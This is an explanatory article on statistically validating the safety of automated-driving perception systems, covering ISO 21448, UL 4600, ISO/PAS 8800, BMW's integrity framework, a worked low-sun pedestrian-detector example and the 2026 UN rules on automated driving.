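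ISO 21448 requires evidence that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets the same acceptance criteria as the risk from known ones. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) lists exploratory driving and long-term fleet tests among the recommended methods. Test driving can put an upper limit on the unknown risk without anyone identifying the scenarios, because every failure counts, whatever its cause. The standard's worked example uses the zero-failure calculation, so the required failure-free distance at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the acceptable failure rate. The test routes have to cover the scenarios the car will meet in use.

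A manufacturer also can't extend the test after a failure. Suppose it plans a test that allows no failures, sees one, and keeps driving to the distance required for a test that allows one. A car whose failure rate is exactly at the limit then has about a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%, and each further extension raises that chance.

Discoveries during the test give a rough idea of how much is still unknown. If 12 triggering conditions each occur exactly once in 100,000 hours of driving, the car will probably keep encountering new ones at about 12 per 100,000 hours. This is called the Good–Turing estimate, and it covers only conditions that somebody would notice.

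There is no general agreement on how much test driving is enough. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft of another ISO document, which suggests that a car that drives itself without constant supervision needs about as much road testing as current driver-assistance systems. This is hard to justify statistically, because the supervising driver corrects many of a driver-assistance system's errors. They also examined ten ways to reduce the required driving and found that none could fully replace road tests.

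### A pedestrian detector facing low sun

For example, a driverless city taxi whose pedestrian detector uses only cameras may miss a pedestrian when the sun is low and straight ahead. All figures in this example are invented.

The hazard is that the taxi doesn't brake for someone in its path. Under ISO 21448, a manufacturer can set a hazard aside if people can generally control it or if it causes no harm. Neither condition applies here, since the taxi has no driver and a collision can kill.

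The manufacturer therefore sets an acceptance criterion, such as at most one pedestrian injured because of low sun per 100 million hours. If one dangerous miss in ten injures somebody, because the pedestrian gets out of the way in the other nine, the detector is allowed one dangerous miss per 10 million hours.

Engineers then trace the misses to a triggering condition, in this case sunlight that saturates the camera. Recordings show that the taxi meets a pedestrian in its path in such light once per 100 hours. As Betschinske and colleagues explain, an annex to ISO 21448 allows the manufacturer to split the failure rate:

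misses per hour = encounters per hour × probability of a miss per encounter

To stay within the limit, the detector may miss at most one pedestrian in 100,000. Thirty million hours of driving without a miss would support the limit directly, and those hours would contain 300,000 encounters with pedestrians. The split does not by itself reduce this driving, but it lets the manufacturer stage the encounters with dummies instead of waiting for them.

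Both factors are estimates, however, and either could be wrong. To be 95% confident in the result of multiplying them, the manufacturer can require 97.5% confidence in each, which raises the number of encounters to about 370,000, or about ten years of testing at 100 staged encounters a day.

The manufacturer could instead restrict the operating domain, by keeping the taxi parked or sending it along another street when the sun is low and ahead. Suppose this avoids 99% of the encounters:

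| | Without the restriction | With the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters in low sun | 1 per 100 hours | 1 per 10,000 hours |
| Acceptable probability of a miss | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Encounters required without a miss | 370,000 | 3,700 |
| Time at 100 a day | 10 years | 37 days |

The 99% figure also needs evidence. The taxi can calculate the sun's position from the time, its location and its heading, so this restriction doesn't depend on the camera the sun is blinding. But the calculation can't predict sunlight reflected from a wet road or a glass building. If most of the remaining encounters involve reflections, 3,700 tests facing the sun itself won't cover most of them.

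Restricting the operating domain can also make the safety target stricter. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* points out that human drivers may have fewer accidents in the reduced domain. If people also crash more often in low sun, an automated taxi that avoids low sun has to match their lower crash rate in the remaining hours.

Passing the low-sun test doesn't show that the detector will meet its target in fog. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a study of lidar detection, notes that none of the earlier work it reviews examined whether a target met under one condition is also met under another.

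ISO 21448 requires the manufacturer to monitor the cars after launch and check its estimate of the remaining risk. Records could show how often the taxis drove into low sun despite the restriction, and how often the detector reported a pedestrian only at short range, but there may still be no record of pedestrians it missed completely.

### Component probabilities at BMW

The taxi example assumes that some inputs are known, such as the share of misses that injure somebody (one in ten), but in practice these are uncertain too. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes how BMW accounted for this uncertainty when it developed a system that drives by itself in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The published numbers are illustrative.

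For short-lived hazards, the framework calculates

injuries per hour = scenarios per hour × probability of a wrong response × probability of a collision × probability of an injury

One example is a tree falling between the car and the vehicle ahead, which happens six times per billion hours by the framework's estimate. Even if the car never reacted, this would cause only 0.6 severe injuries per billion hours, so the risk is acceptable under the framework without any safety measure. A perception component can therefore fail every time in a sufficiently rare scenario and still be acceptable.

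Another example is a vehicle that has stopped partly in the car's lane, which happens once in 50 hours. To keep deaths below one per billion hours, the car may fail to respond in at most one of 2 million such scenarios. Demonstrating this for the whole car would take about 2 million successful responses, or 100 million hours of driving. The framework instead uses three sensor channels with a majority vote. If the channels were independent and equally reliable, each could fail once in about 2,450 scenarios, and encountering that many scenarios would take about 122,000 hours of driving.

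To show how uncertainty enters the calculation, the framework imagines 1,000 encounters with pedestrians in which the three sensors have 0, 1 and 2 misses. The sensor with no misses doesn't get a failure probability of zero. Each sensor gets a distribution of possible failure probabilities, starting from the assumption that all values are equally plausible. After k misses in n encounters, the average of this distribution is

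(k + 1) / (n + 2)

The three sensors have estimated miss rates of 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If they fail independently, the probability that at least two miss the same pedestrian is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 91,000 encounters. A test of the combined system would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate.

An assessor should be careful with this result because it is an average, not an upper limit. Using the 95% upper limit for each sensor would give 6.3 × 10⁻⁵, almost six times as much. The assumption that sensors fail independently matters even more, because if one scene in 10,000 made two sensors fail together, the combined failure probability would be about ten times the published figure. The framework assumes independence only for this first example and includes a later step for dependent failures.

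It also uses sensitivity analysis to show how much each uncertain input affects the total risk. Engineers can use this to decide whether to improve a sensor or collect more data about it. According to the framework, ISO 21448 recommends breaking down a target for the whole car into targets for its components, but is vague about how.

### Safety cases and machine learning

An assessor usually gets this evidence as part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous products, consists largely of claims that such an argument should cover. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) explains that the standard doesn't prescribe particular perception tests. But to support the claim that perception works acceptably, a manufacturer must provide at least the rates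 of misses and false detections.

The manufacturer also decides what "safe" means. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that UL 4600 defines a safe system as one whose remaining risk is acceptable according to its own safety case. This lets a manufacturer adapt the argument to its product, but it could also choose a target it already meets. UL 4600 partly guards against this with long lists of unusual conditions to consider, and it highly recommends adding up the risks for the whole system. An assessor would still have to judge whether the target is strict enough.

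ISO/PAS 8800 covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles and extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to machine learning. It shifts the emphasis from the program code to the data and the development tools. For the taxi's detector, relevant evidence would include how many training images show pedestrians against a low sun and how accurate their labels are.

UL 4600 is useful for finding gaps in the safety argument for the whole vehicle, and ISO/PAS 8800 for checking how the developer built and tested the neural network. But ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that somebody has already set an error rate for the network to meet. BMW's framework criticises this assumption because the existing standards don't explain how to derive that rate for cars that drive without supervision.

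### Worn signs, graffiti and attacks

ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats; a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers attacks that exploit a vehicle's security vulnerabilities. An analyst using that standard rates how feasible an attack is, for example by the time, expertise and equipment it requires, and how serious its impact would be. Like Chakraborty and Chen's scores for attacks on autonomous vehicles, these ratings rank risks but don't estimate how often attacks will happen.

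This division works well for a hacked computer or a foggy camera. Road signs are harder to classify:

| Why the car misreads a sign | Standard that applies |
|---|---|
| A loose cable distorts the camera image | ISO 26262 |
| The paint on the sign has faded | ISO 21448 |
| Somebody has sprayed a name on the sign | Probably ISO 21448 |
| Somebody has added a pattern designed to fool cars | Probably ISO/SAE 21434 |

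ISO 21448 covers the effects of weather, other road users and passive infrastructure, which should include a worn sign. Ordinary graffiti is probably covered too, because whoever paints it isn't trying to affect a car. It is less clear whether the standard covers a pattern designed to fool the vision system. The attacker never touches the car or its software, so a security team might not regard the weakness as a vehicle security vulnerability. If the safety team has already excluded it as an attack, nobody analyses it. BMW's framework warns of similar gaps in responsibility where automotive standards meet.

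How often a car fails because of marks on road signs depends on how common those marks are, whether they are accidental or deliberate. A survey of road signs would count both kinds together, since the surveyor usually can't tell them apart. The safety team could use the total to estimate current exposure, but the security team would still have to consider whether attackers might add many more.

A practical remedy is to treat every successful attack pattern as a potential triggering condition and look for harmless things that resemble it. Such things may well exist, since many people who saw Ma and colleagues' imitation signs thought the signs were likely to appear in daily life.

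A revision of ISO 21448 began in October 2025, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. The working draft's scope, as listed in ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* in July 2026, still excludes cybersecurity threats.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

UL 4600 is voluntary, but many countries will soon have binding rules. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the forum voted on identical rules under two international agreements. Under one, countries recognise each other's approvals, but the United States, Canada and China voted under the other, which has no mutual recognition. The rules don't cover driver assistance, so they wouldn't apply to Tesla's supervised system.

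An official told AFP that he expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027. *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a report by the Emirates' news agency WAM, put their entry into force about one month after the vote. The two dates may refer to different agreements.

Manufacturers will need a safety case, an audited system for managing safety, and evidence from simulation, test tracks and roads. They will also have to monitor their cars in service and report on how the cars perform. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, a co-chair of the group drafting the rules said at a meeting in March that the rules relied more on these elements than on strict tests with pass marks. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the draft had no single performance threshold.

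The rules require automated driving to be at least as good as a competent human driver. An assessor would struggle to turn that requirement into a failure rate, for the same reason that Waymo can't compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers.

The drafting group is still working on the details. An October 2026 paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs includes testing safety cases and generating evidence among the topics that need more work. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the motoring federation FIA, describes the rules as the beginning of a regulatory framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

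### Numerical targets or safety arguments

Safety engineers disagree about how much an approval should depend on numerical targets for components. BMW's framework favours numbers because even approximate calculations often lead to more consistent decisions than purely qualitative judgement. Numerical targets also give engineers something to test. Without one, an assessor of the taxi's detector couldn't say whether 370 clean encounters were enough or 370,000 were needed.

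Philip Koopman, who criticized Waymo's explanation for its school-bus violations, puts more weight on the safety argument and on what happens after launch. He told a congressional hearing that he is the primary author of UL 4600 (Koopman, 2023, *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*). His slides (Koopman, 2021) propose a "positive trust balance" based on rigorous engineering, practicable validation, a strong safety culture and feedback from the field. They break down the claim that a car avoids pedestrians into claims that it detects them, steers around them and stops if it can't, each of which needs its own evidence. After launch, measurements tied to these claims, called safety performance indicators, show whether the claims still hold.

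This approach has an advantage when the required failure rate is too low to demonstrate before launch. A calculated rate also depends on an assumed mix of scenes, and an indicator can show that the assumption was wrong. Even meeting a target may not be enough. Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, argues that "absence of unreasonable risk" means only that a car isn't dangerous enough to be recalled. He compares it to food that is merely non-toxic, which most people wouldn't consider fit to eat.

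Supporters of numerical targets can reply that a persuasive argument may hide weak evidence. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, note that engineers often leave unclear why a particular indicator makes a car safer. They propose more indicators to check whether the original ones work as expected. Field indicators also measure a hazard only after the public has been exposed to it.

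An indicator can be useful without waiting for injuries. Suppose the taxi's safety case assumes that the detector reports one pedestrian in 10,000 late, and the fleet meets a million pedestrians a week. The manufacturer would expect about 100 late detections a week. If a software update raised the number to 150, the manufacturer could notice within a week, because so large an increase would almost never happen by chance. With an injury rate of one per 100 million hours, the same proportional increase would take years to detect. But the indicator still needs a numerical threshold, and it can't include pedestrians that the detector never reports.

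In practice, the two sides overlap. UL 4600 requires miss and false detection rates as evidence, and BMW's framework includes monitoring in service, with the option of switching the system off on certain stretches of road. The two sides differ mainly over what to do when a manufacturer can't demonstrate the target before launch. An assessor who treats the target as a condition of approval would require a different design or a smaller operating domain, while one who relies more on the safety argument might accept other evidence and a cautious launch with close monitoring.

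*Using Complementary Risk Acceptance Criteria to Structure Assurance Cases*, by Kläs, Adler and colleagues, proposes making both kinds of argument. One part of the safety case would show that the component meets a probabilistic target at a stated confidence, and the other would justify the risk by a separate criterion. For the taxi, the first part could use the 3,700 clean encounters in low sun. The second would have to address what those tests leave out, such as reflections from wet roads and glass buildings.
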